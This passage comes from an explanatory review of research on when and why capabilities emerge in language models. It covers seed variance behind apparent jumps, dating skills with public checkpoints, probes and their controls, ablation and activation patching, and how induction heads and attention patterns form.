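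A steadily rising chance of success can easily look like a jump. Suppose that at five model sizes the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that a model scores 90 if it learns the skill and 0 if it doesn't. The average scores would rise in a straight line: 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81. A laboratory that trains only one model per size can't see this line, because each of its scores will be 0 or 90. It has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0 to 90, and a 41% chance of seeing scores fall at least once as size increases. In the remaining cases, every model fails or every model succeeds.

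Using the same seed number at every size doesn't solve this, because the starting weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. In a counting task with the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues found one seed number that gave a sharp jump across sizes and another that gave a nearly straight line.

They then tested whether scoring by exact match was creating the two groups. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any token, then averaged these values over all the answers. This measure has no threshold and, unlike an average over tokens, doesn't hide a few bad errors among many correct digits. The runs still formed two groups by this measure.

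So each run either learned the skill or failed to, even though the chance of learning it rose gradually. Zhao and colleagues did find an abrupt change with size, but at a smaller size than a single-run chart would suggest. Success first became possible at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. They call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect on the sequence lengths they had trained on, but they never succeeded on longer sequences, however wide the models were.

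The counting task also offers another explanation for scores that fall before they rise. As Zhao and colleagues made the models wider, the average score fell over a range of sizes and then recovered. It fell because runs became less likely to succeed, even though the average among successful runs improved throughout. Wei's examples of falling scores might have a similar explanation, but nobody can tell from one run per size.

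### From toy models to language models

To test the idea on real language models, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, which turns the internal state into token probabilities. They then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they did this with 80 different sets of random weights for each data mixture.

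- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero, because the models did not produce answers in the required multiple-choice format.
- With 10%, the runs split. One group stayed near zero, while the other scored 25% or more, where 25% is what guessing would give.
- With 20%, all 80 runs scored at about 25% or above.

The larger model, trained on the 10% mixture with 80 replacements, consistently scored around chance or better. Adding data and adding parameters therefore had similar effects. For some of the other mixtures, the team had the resources for only 20 runs of the larger model.

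The split in the smaller model remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy. A statistical test for more than one peak in the distribution gave p < 0.001. But the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so the models that failed did not look badly trained by that measure.

This is weaker evidence than 80 complete pretraining runs would be. All the models took nearly everything from the same pretrained network, and only the last attention layer and the output layer started with random weights. Much of the gap between the groups came from learning to answer in the right format, and the retrained models did not fully recover the original model's MMLU ability. The experiment shows that seeds can split a real language model's results into groups, but not how often this happens when developers train a large model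 from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues trained smaller language models from scratch on artificial English sentences to see how the models would turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should move "does" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A model that instead moves the first auxiliary verb will produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions were consistent with both rules.

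With three layers, the models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The runs at 0% failed because they had learned the simpler rule and applied it consistently, not because they had too little capacity to learn a rule.

Complete pretraining runs on real text also provide evidence, though only for small models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated string, some of the smaller models never learned to answer correctly, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The point in training at which they succeeded also varied from seed to seed. Ten successes out of ten are still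 compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The main analysis also used only one prompt for each task.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found much less variation in Pythia models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each. They looked at accuracy on whole benchmarks, which was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

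These findings are compatible, because a benchmark average can stay steady while individual skills appear and disappear. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers question by question. Agreement between models with different seeds was only about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Seeds therefore probably matter more for a claim about one narrow skill than for a claim about an average over thousands of questions.

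When repeated training is too expensive, the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run gives a rough estimate of ordinary noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this variation closely tracked the variation from different starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). The estimate can show that a two-point difference is within the noise. It is unlikely to reveal a split between runs like the one in the addition experiment, because a run that never learns the skill could score consistently low at all its final checkpoints.

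### Judging a claimed jump

Wei and colleagues were right that useful abilities can appear in larger models when the scores of smaller models gave no sign of them. Schaeffer and colleagues were also right that exact-match scoring and short tests can make steady progress look like a leap, and their explanation should be the default for any task with long answers. Du and colleagues showed that some thresholds remain when the measure changes, and that loss is often a better guide than model size. Zhao and colleagues showed that a difference between two runs can be real even if the skill doesn't require the larger model.

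A claimed jump is probably an artefact, or at least not an effect of size, if:

- it disappears when the same answers receive partial credit, and the exact-match scores are close to p^L
- the small models score zero on a test of only a few hundred questions, but succeed occasionally on a longer one
- the last failing model and the first successful one are far apart in size, and models in between fill the gap with a steady rise
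- smaller models score just as well once they reach the same loss
- another seed at the same size gives the opposite result
- someone picked the task and measure from a large number of combinations, and related tests show nothing similar

Pooling many tests guards against the last of these. When Anthropic claimed a large advance in hacking ability for Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them measured the ability to exploit software flaws. The model scored about seven months ahead of the trend, so the advance did not depend on one favourable test. But Epoch AI plotted the index against release date, so the comparison does not show what caused the advance.

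A smooth curve needs checking too. If the small models improve but all still score worse than guessing, as Du and colleagues suspected for LaMDA's Brier scores, we can learn little from the curve about when the models began to do the task.

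## Finding when a capability appears in training

Knowing when a capability appeared in a training run narrows down its causes, because later training text and later changes inside the network can't have produced it. To find when it appeared, a researcher needs checkpoints from the run, a test of the capability, and a rule for what counts as passing.

### Dating one skill

Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to estimate when skills appeared in Pythia, which has 154 checkpoints per run. For each seed, they checked whether the final model predicted the right next token for a prompt, such as a string of digits that starts to repeat. If it did, they searched for the first checkpoint that also succeeded, halving the range at each test, so they needed about eight tests instead of 154. They estimated that the skill appeared midway between that checkpoint and the one before it.

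For most of a Pythia run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. If a model fails at step 40,000 and succeeds at step 41,000, the estimate is step 40,500, give or take 500 steps (about 1 billion tokens). That is precise enough for most purposes, but gaps between checkpoints matter much more near the start of training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested how well Pythia models copy random sequences. At step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, seeing a sequence for the second time lowered the loss by only 0.022. At the next checkpoint tested, it lowered the loss by 9.7. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so nobody can tell from the public files whether the jump took ten steps or 400. Researchers can narrow the estimate by restarting training from step 512 and saving checkpoints more often.

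Halving the range works only if a model never loses a skill once it has it. Baherwani and colleagues checked this for their tasks, but it isn't always true. The smallest model in the copying study, with 70 million parameters, partly lost the skill. The induction score of its best attention head fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Someone who tested that checkpoint during a search could conclude that the skill had not yet appeared. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that Pythia-410M reached 28% on a hard task at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. It is safer to test checkpoints across the whole run and count a skill as acquired only if the model passes at several in a row.

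Across several seeds, some of the smaller models never learned to continue the repeated string. An average date that leaves out those runs makes small models appear to learn faster than they do, so a report should give the number of failed runs along with the dates for the successful ones.

It is less clear how much model size affects when a capability appears. Baherwani and colleagues found that, among models of up to 410 million parameters, larger ones acquired skills earlier on average. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that Pythia models of different sizes tended to develop abilities after about the same number of tokens. Both findings could be right if size affects timing mostly among very small models.

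### Model families with public checkpoints

Few developers release checkpoints, and fewer still release the data behind them. These are the main families:

| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Public checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 300 billion | Step 0, then 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens); ten seeds for sizes up to 410M | Public, in a known order |
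| GPT-2 reruns | 124M, 355M | About 200 billion | 600 per run; five seeds per size | Public web text |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 4 to 6.6 trillion for 7B and above | For the 7B, several before step 1,000, then gaps as short as 1,000 steps (4.2 billion tokens) | Public |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9 trillion | For the 7B, step 0, then none until step 1,000; later training stages included | Public for every stage |
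| Amber | 7B | 1.3 trillion | 360, about 3.5 billion tokens apart | Published mixture of sources |
| SwaFlow | 150M to 3B | 2 trillion or more | Every 40 billion tokens | Public, in an order that the code can regenerate |

Pythia is still the best choice for studying early skills and comparing seeds. All the original models were trained on the same text in the same order, and *Pythia* (2023) explains that researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data behind it. For the copying jump, they could look up the roughly 500,000 sequences used between steps 512 and 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also released the shuffled data for their additional seeds, but their largest models have only 410 million parameters. When they wrote in 2025, another group had trained ten 7B models with different starting weights but had not released the checkpoints.

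The OLMo models are closer to current practice, with trillions of training tokens and a mid-training stage. *OLMo* (2024) introduced the first generation, along with tools that show which data the model read at each step. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used a separate set of 37 checkpoints from the start of OLMo 2 1B's training, taken every 1,000 steps up to about 76 billion tokens.

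Mid-training makes it harder to trace a single path through a run. The final OLMo 2 7B is an average of three models, each trained on 50 billion tokens in a different order (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) had to follow just one of the three, so the last mid-training checkpoint in its series is not the released model. Step numbers can also mislead. In the Olmo 3 checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), the count restarts with each stage, so "step 1,000" can mean the beginning of pretraining or a point more than 1.4 million steps later.

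SwaFlow is the newest family, from November 2026. Its main models recover text from noise instead of predicting the next token. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) also includes ordinary next-token models at the three smaller sizes, trained on the same data in the same order, so the two training methods can be compared directly. Anyone can resume training from a released checkpoint, but the first checkpoint after the start of training comes at 40 billion tokens, long after Pythia models have learned to copy. Other families have the same problem. The comparison of public checkpoints in *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes SmolLM3, whose checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart.

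### The order in which skills appear

Checkpoints that are too far apart to show exactly when a skill appears may still show which skills come first. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills coming before the combinations built from them. They called this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis.

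They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word or naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks mostly chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

The models came from four families (Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360, which includes Amber and the code-heavy Crystal) and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The group tested about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. They dated each skill to the first checkpoint that scored above 80%.

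To compare two models, they ranked the tasks by when each appeared in each model's training and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average over all 45 pairs of models was 0.81. The lowest correlation was 0.64, between Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 13B, and the highest was 0.93. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, despite their very different training data. Copying and simple pronoun questions came first, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation, and finally multi-step and combined tasks.

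The agreement depends on the fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues also dated each skill to the point where a model reached 80% of its own best score, and for nine of the models the average correlation fell to 0.50, with one pair at 0.08. They prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach 80% of its best score and still be bad at the task. A model whose best translation score is 10% passes at 8%. That is a good reason, but a fixed threshold also tends to put hard tasks last in every model, so the result may show little more than that the same tasks are hard for different models. The group also placed all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of that model's ranking, which can raise the correlation when models fail at the same tasks.

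The three logic tests had only 12 questions each, with answers such as "True". A model guessing between two equally likely answers has a 2% chance of getting at least 10 right, but about a 32% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts. Requiring a model to pass at three checkpoints in a row prevents most lucky passes. When Liu and colleagues did this, the average correlation was still 0.79, so luck doesn't explain the agreement.

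In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both. Those three cases all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task may have been harder because it used whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined versions used single words.

These results fit the hypothesis, but exact-match scoring would produce much of the same order anyway. Suppose a task has two steps with independent errors. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time passes an 80% threshold on both simple tests but scores only 72% on the combination. It won't reach 80% on the combination until it gets each step right about 89% of the time. The combined skill would therefore appear later even if the model learned it at the same time as the two steps. A better test would be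 to delay one component during training and see whether the combined skill is also delayed.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curves of combined tasks from the model's internal state. For each task, they computed a function vector by averaging either the state at the end of the prompt or the output of a few important attention heads, over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then left out one combined task at a time and predicted its score at each checkpoint from the scores of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar function vectors.

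The predictions had an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model (1 is perfect). In OLMo 2 7B, R² was 0.99 for translating French into capitalised English but only 0.51 for English into capitalised French. Predicting from the simple tasks alone raised the average error in every model, by 13.5 percentage points overall, so the curves of other combined tasks contained information missing from the simple tasks' curves.

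This R² measures whether two curves have the same shape, so a prediction can score well even if it is much too high or too low. Most scores rise during training, so simply averaging the other tasks' curves would achieve part of this R². The method also needs correct answers to the left-out task, so it can reconstruct how a model learned a skill but can't forecast a skill the model still lacks.

### Jumps hidden in the average loss

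All these methods start with a skill that researchers chose to test. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden improvements without choosing the skills first. Many sudden drops in loss can add up to a smooth fall in the average loss if they happen at different times. To find these drops, they split the loss in two ways.

First, they followed the loss on each example separately. Examples whose losses drop at the same time may depend on the same skill. But one example can need several skills, so they also split each change in loss by direction in weight space. A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to many weights at once. Over a short stretch of training, the change in loss on one example is roughly

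the sum, over all directions, of (slope of the loss along the direction) × (distance the weights moved along it)

plus a small correction for curvature. If the slope is −0.5 and the weights move 0.02, that direction lowers the loss by 0.01. Adding up these changes over the run gives each example a separate curve for each direction. The group chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply, dropped those that did not lower the average loss over the whole run, and grouped examples with similar curves.

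They tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% when they also split the loss by direction. About 36% of the groups found this way had a jump after step 1,000, when the average loss was already almost flat. Ordinary loss curves showed no such late jumps.

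In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the researchers kept 26 directions, 22 of which had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" came after the first clause of a sentence. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the addition task because the researchers refined the grammatical descriptions after looking at the groups. For addition, they knew in advance which digits needed a carry.

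The method also needs far more checkpoints than public model families provide. In the addition experiment, the group measured the loss every 20 steps. The formula is accurate only for small changes in the weights, so it could be badly wrong over Pythia's usual gap of 1,000 steps. Finding the important directions in a large model also takes a lot of compute. For now, the experiments mainly show that a smooth loss curve is not evidence that a model learned its skills gradually.

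### Skills that appear before the right answers

A model may have a skill before it can give the answer in the form a test requires. Early checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B answer questions in full sentences, so *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) scored each answer by the fact it stated. A test that accepted only one-word answers would have dated the skill to when the model learned to give short answers. Examples in the prompt can show the model the required format, and comparing the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer avoids much of the problem.

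Even those probabilities can lag behind what the model represents internally, because they depend on the output layer, which the model also has to learn. He et al. trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the internal state, to tell whether the subject of a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by training step 512, when the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still no better than chance.

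In Pythia, the readout changes most between about steps 512 and 1,600, close to when the models learn to copy. To test whether the readout's learning speed affects when a capability seems to appear, He et al. trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in that speed. With a faster readout, the gap between what a probe could find and what the model could answer closed sooner, but the final losses were within 0.06 of each other. Each model was trained only once, and the readout makes up a much larger share of such a small model than of a larger one. Still, a capability dated to the first few thousand steps should be reported with a probe result. The probe shows only that the information is present. The internal tests in the next section are needed to find out whether the model uses it.

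Steerability is another separate ability, and it can appear much later. Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal state to push its output towards a concept, such as anger. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tested when steering starts to work in Crystal, using checkpoints 15,000 steps apart. They gave each checkpoint pairs of short scenarios, one angry and one not, and found the main direction in which the internal states differed. They then added that direction to the model's upper layers as it wrote, and ChatGPT rated how angry the text was.

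Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. The model could express anger before then when prompted. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and were harder to control. On multiple-choice questions, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones.

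The order of these events is more reliable than the 68% figure. Base models rarely gave usable replies, so She and colleagues lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint on conversations before testing it, which may have changed when the events appeared. They also used the same steering strength throughout. If the internal states grew or shrank during training, the steering would have been weaker or stronger relative to them at different checkpoints. Testing several strengths at each checkpoint would show how much of the late jump comes from using a single strength.

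## Finding the internal change behind a capability

Almost everything inside a network changes during any stretch of training, so knowing when a capability appeared still leaves many possible causes. Researchers narrow these down with increasingly strong tests. They can read information from the network's activity, remove part of that activity, or copy part of it from a model that has the skill into one that lacks it.

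### Probes and their controls

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a checkpoint represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. Fitting a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Collect phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", and label each one plural or singular.
2. Run the model on every phrase and record its internal state at the last word, at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed.
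3. Find a weight for each number in that state, so that the weighted sum is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones.
4. Score the probe on phrases whose nouns played no part in step 3.

He et al. used a probe to find subject number in Pythia-6.9B before the model's answers reflected it. They kept phrases with the same noun together when they divided the data into training and test sets. If "keys" had appeared in both sets, the probe could have memorised that this word is plural.

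A high score can also come from the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability by training probes on the internal states of ELMo, an older language model. Some probes learned to identify parts of speech. As a control, others learned labels that had been assigned at random, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same one of 45 labels wherever it appeared. Grammar can't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the random labels.

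| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is as accurate as the linear one, but it can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

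Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). The probe may have scored higher on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from that layer.

High selectivity is slightly weaker evidence that a model genuinely encodes a property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially. The control score therefore depends on the model's internal states as well as on the probe. Between two checkpoints, selectivity could change because words became easier to identify from those states, even if the model's encoding of grammar stayed the same.

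To study checkpoints, He and colleagues used three other controls: a probe on the untrained model, a probe given only the words of the prompt, and a probe on random numbers. In Pythia-6.9B, the last two stayed near chance on subject number, so neither the wording nor the fitting procedure explains the early success. A failed probe is harder to interpret because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, it shows only that a linear probe can't detect the property at that point in the network.

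Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can extract with what the model uses, in seven models with public checkpoints. They split the internal state at a layer into components, searched for a small set that preserved a chosen target, and ran the rest of the model on that set. They typically needed 83.4% of the components to preserve what a simple probe could extract from the layer, but only 6.6% to preserve the model's own predictions, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points with that smaller set.

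The exact ratio depends on how strongly the search penalised large sets, and the group used only one setting. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of what a probe can detect has little effect on the next token.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing part of a model's activity and measuring how its answers change. In a common version, researchers find the direction a probe uses, subtract it from the model's internal state, and let the model finish. They usually conclude that the model needed the information if accuracy falls, and that it didn't if accuracy holds.

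Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a state stores the same answer in two places and the probe uses one of them. Deleting that copy disables the probe but leaves the other intact. Whether the model fails depends on which copy the model uses.

Jiang tested this on small models and on pretrained models fine-tuned for tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets. After each deletion, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In one model, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after, and in another it went from 0.987 to 0.988. On the bracket task, the model lost nearly a third of its accuracy after the deletion, even though the information was still there. A large drop shows that the model relies on the deleted direction, but not that it needs the information.

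A better test keeps removing directions until no new linear probe beats chance, then deletes all of them from the model as it runs. Deleting many directions is harmful in itself, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In two pretrained models, the full deletion reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 3%. One of the two was a Mamba model (a type of network that doesn't use attention), tested on tracking whether a count was odd or even. It had lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang earlier deleted a single direction, but it lost almost all of it after the full deletion.

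This method can still miss information stored nonlinearly, or remove other information that shares the same directions. Jiang also found that in every pretrained model, probes worked best several layers after the point where deletion did the most damage. The layer with the best probe score is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses the information.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.90 after a plural subject and 0.10 after a singular one. A researcher runs the model on the singular sentence but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the plural run. If the probability of "are" rises to 0.70, patching that head has restored (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 75%, of the difference. This percentage measures a causal effect on the answer, unlike a probe score.

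Several things can go wrong:

- The patch may be too broad. Near the end of the network, the full state at the last word determines the answer, so copying all of it will always work and shows very little.
- Another component may take over when the researcher removes one, which hides its usual role. Setting activity to zero can also cause damage simply because the model never meets such states in normal use.
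- A patch along one direction can change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Jiang credits this finding to Makelov and colleagues.
- The researcher may read one quantity and overwrite another. In Mamba models, Jiang found that saving the wrong output gives the state from one block too early, which differs from the right one by 31% in the middle of the network and over 90% at the ends.
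- The layer that patching identifies may not be the best one to edit, so locating a behaviour doesn't automatically give a way to change it.

### How induction heads form

The formation of induction heads is the best-studied example of an internal change behind a skill. In the letter with "account 7351", a head in an earlier layer records, at the position of 7351, that the previous token was "account". At the final "account", the induction head computes a query that matches the key at 7351, so it attends there and raises the probability of 7351. A standard one-layer transformer can't do this because each of its keys depends only on the token at its own position.

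Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. They used that term to cover more than learning a task from examples, and measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 before about 2.5 billion training tokens, and roughly 0.4 after 5 billion. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token, on a geometric average.

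Induction heads formed during the same period, in models of many sizes. The only visible bump in the training loss also occurred then. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and very little of the improvement.

The changes in individual predictions also fit the mechanism. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. A general improvement in language skills wouldn't explain that mistake.

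None of this rules out a common cause. The models may have learned at that point to combine heads across layers, which would have made induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible at the same time. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, so two changes that happened at different times could easily appear to coincide.

To get stronger evidence, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it. This blending does the job of the earlier head that an induction head normally depends on. With the change, one-layer models also showed the improvement in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. The induction hypothesis predicts both results, though the altered keys might help other mechanisms too.

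Their best evidence came from removing heads from trained models one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context improvement came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, the heads clearly contributed, but the evidence that they supplied most of the improvement was weaker. The group had no such tests for its full-scale models, and rated the evidence there as correlational. It also warned that a steady score of 0.4 after the jump doesn't mean the mechanism stayed the same for the rest of training.

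Olsson and colleagues therefore showed that induction heads cause most of this improvement in very small models and probably contribute in large ones. It is a separate question whether these heads explain how a large model learns a new task from examples. A later study, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, notes that the original work also left open why a model forms several such heads and why they appear so suddenly.

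### Patching a skill into an earlier checkpoint

Earlier work looked for causes in specially built small models, but Baherwani and colleagues looked for them in the Pythia runs where they had recorded when skills appeared. The timing varied between seeds. Pythia's seeds change both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the starting weights may not be the only source of this variation.

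The group examined four skills, mostly with one prompt each:

- copying the last token of a repeated string
- completing a word that appeared earlier, such as adding "tion" to "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the right person in a sentence about someone giving something to someone else, known as indirect object identification

The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Since probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring can't have created this jump.

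To find the cause, the researchers took the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded. They ran the later model on the prompt and saved each head's attention pattern, the weights that determine how much information each position takes from the others. They then ran the earlier model on the same prompt, forcing one head at a time to use its later pattern and leaving everything else unchanged, including the information that the head moved. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer, then replaced the patterns of the top-ranked heads all at once.

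Patching up to 16 of the earlier model's heads recovered most of the later model's performance. Patching more heads gave a larger gain, so no single head was responsible. For string copying, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly in the earlier model. In the later model, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy, which are the two patterns that induction requires. For the sentence about giving, one head had shifted its attention from "John" to "Mary".

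This is strong evidence that the earlier model could already use the right information and, at least for these prompts, lacked only the attention patterns needed to retrieve it.

But two features of the test make a large effect more likely. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on a prompt and then patched them on the same prompt. Also, on a copying task, a pattern that points to the right token nearly gives the answer. A harder test would be to choose the heads on some prompts and patch them on others, or to compare them with the same number of random heads.

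The group checked whether different copying prompts relied on the same heads. It compared the top 16 heads for pairs of prompts in Pythia-410M, dividing the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. This ratio averaged 0.229, compared with 0.048 for randomly chosen heads, so the prompts share some heads but each also depends on others. The skill also appeared at different times for different prompts. The group suggests this may be because a model learns how to copy separately from learning when to copy.

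Before ranking the heads, the researchers discarded those whose attention to the first token had increased at every position. Many heads develop this pattern, called an attention sink, during training. Many of the heads with the largest effects showed it, especially in the early checkpoints. The remaining heads are easier to interpret, but they may not be the complete mechanism.

### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

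Nobody knows in advance where an attention head should attend in ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks where they knew the correct positions.

The first, a linear map, starts with a random string of bits. The model must predict a second string, in which each bit depends on certain positions in the random string. If a bit depends on positions 2, 7 and 11, it is 1 when an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. The positions stay the same throughout a training run, so the model can learn which ones determine each bit.

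With 16 bits and three relevant positions for each, a one-layer transformer learned in jumps. Its overall loss stayed level for long periods, then fell when the model learned a single output bit. In the most closely examined jump, two heads narrowed their attention to the right positions at the same time. Different seeds learned the output bits in different orders.

Sparsity, the share of positions that matter, had a large effect on difficulty:

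| Bits in the string | Result after up to 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 8 | Learned at every sparsity |
| 16 | Hardest when about half the positions mattered |
| 32 | Almost never learned, except when one position or all of them mattered |

The number of possible sets of positions follows a similar pattern. There are 70 ways to choose 4 positions from 8, and 12,870 ways to choose 8 from 16, but only one way to choose them all. Gradient descent doesn't try every set in turn, so this count can't be the full explanation, but it helps show why the middle cases are hard.

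The second task used cellular automata. Each example starts with a row of coloured cells, and a rule sets each cell's colour in the next row from its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours. The model sees several rows, works out which of 256 rules is in use, and predicts the next cells. Each prediction always depends on the same three cells in the row above, but longer rows put more irrelevant cells between those three and the cell being predicted.

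With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As the rows grew to 256 cells, the loss stayed level for longer and then dropped abruptly. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, even though the rule that produced the data was just as simple. The number of rules and colours had little effect on the length of the initial plateau, unless the task became almost impossible. Examples with few rows could also delay learning, because two rows may not be enough to identify the rule.

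The researchers then added a bias to every head's attention scores so that the heads favoured the correct positions. On the cellular-automaton task, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length, and the model with 512 cells learned almost immediately. On the linear map with 16 bits and eight relevant positions, models that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps finished learning in under 1,000.

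This shows that finding the positions was the main difficulty, and that combining the information from them was easy. In the text experiments, the patched heads came from another model and might have brought several advantages, whereas here the researchers added only the known pattern.

On the artificial tasks, whether a larger model learned sooner also depended on how it was enlarged and on the task. Adding attention heads consistently helped, perhaps because each head adds another chance that one will find the right pattern. Extra layers made the linear map harder to learn, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. On the cellular-automaton task, extra layers helped when there were many rules, and models with very small heads learned slowly.

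The MLP-Mixer, an architecture that learns fixed connections between positions, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the cellular automata. An abrupt jump may therefore be due partly to the architecture rather than the task.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial data before ordinary text. With four seeds, this tended to make the models learn earlier how to complete a repeated word, but it didn't consistently help with numbered lists.

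All the language models in these experiments had fewer than one billion parameters, and the skills were elementary. The artificial tasks also depended on fixed positions, whereas an induction head must attend to different positions in each text, which may be harder or easier to learn. The results make attention patterns a good first thing to check when explaining copying and similar skills, but there is no evidence yet that they explain a jump in something like mathematical reasoning.

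### Syntax heads in BERT

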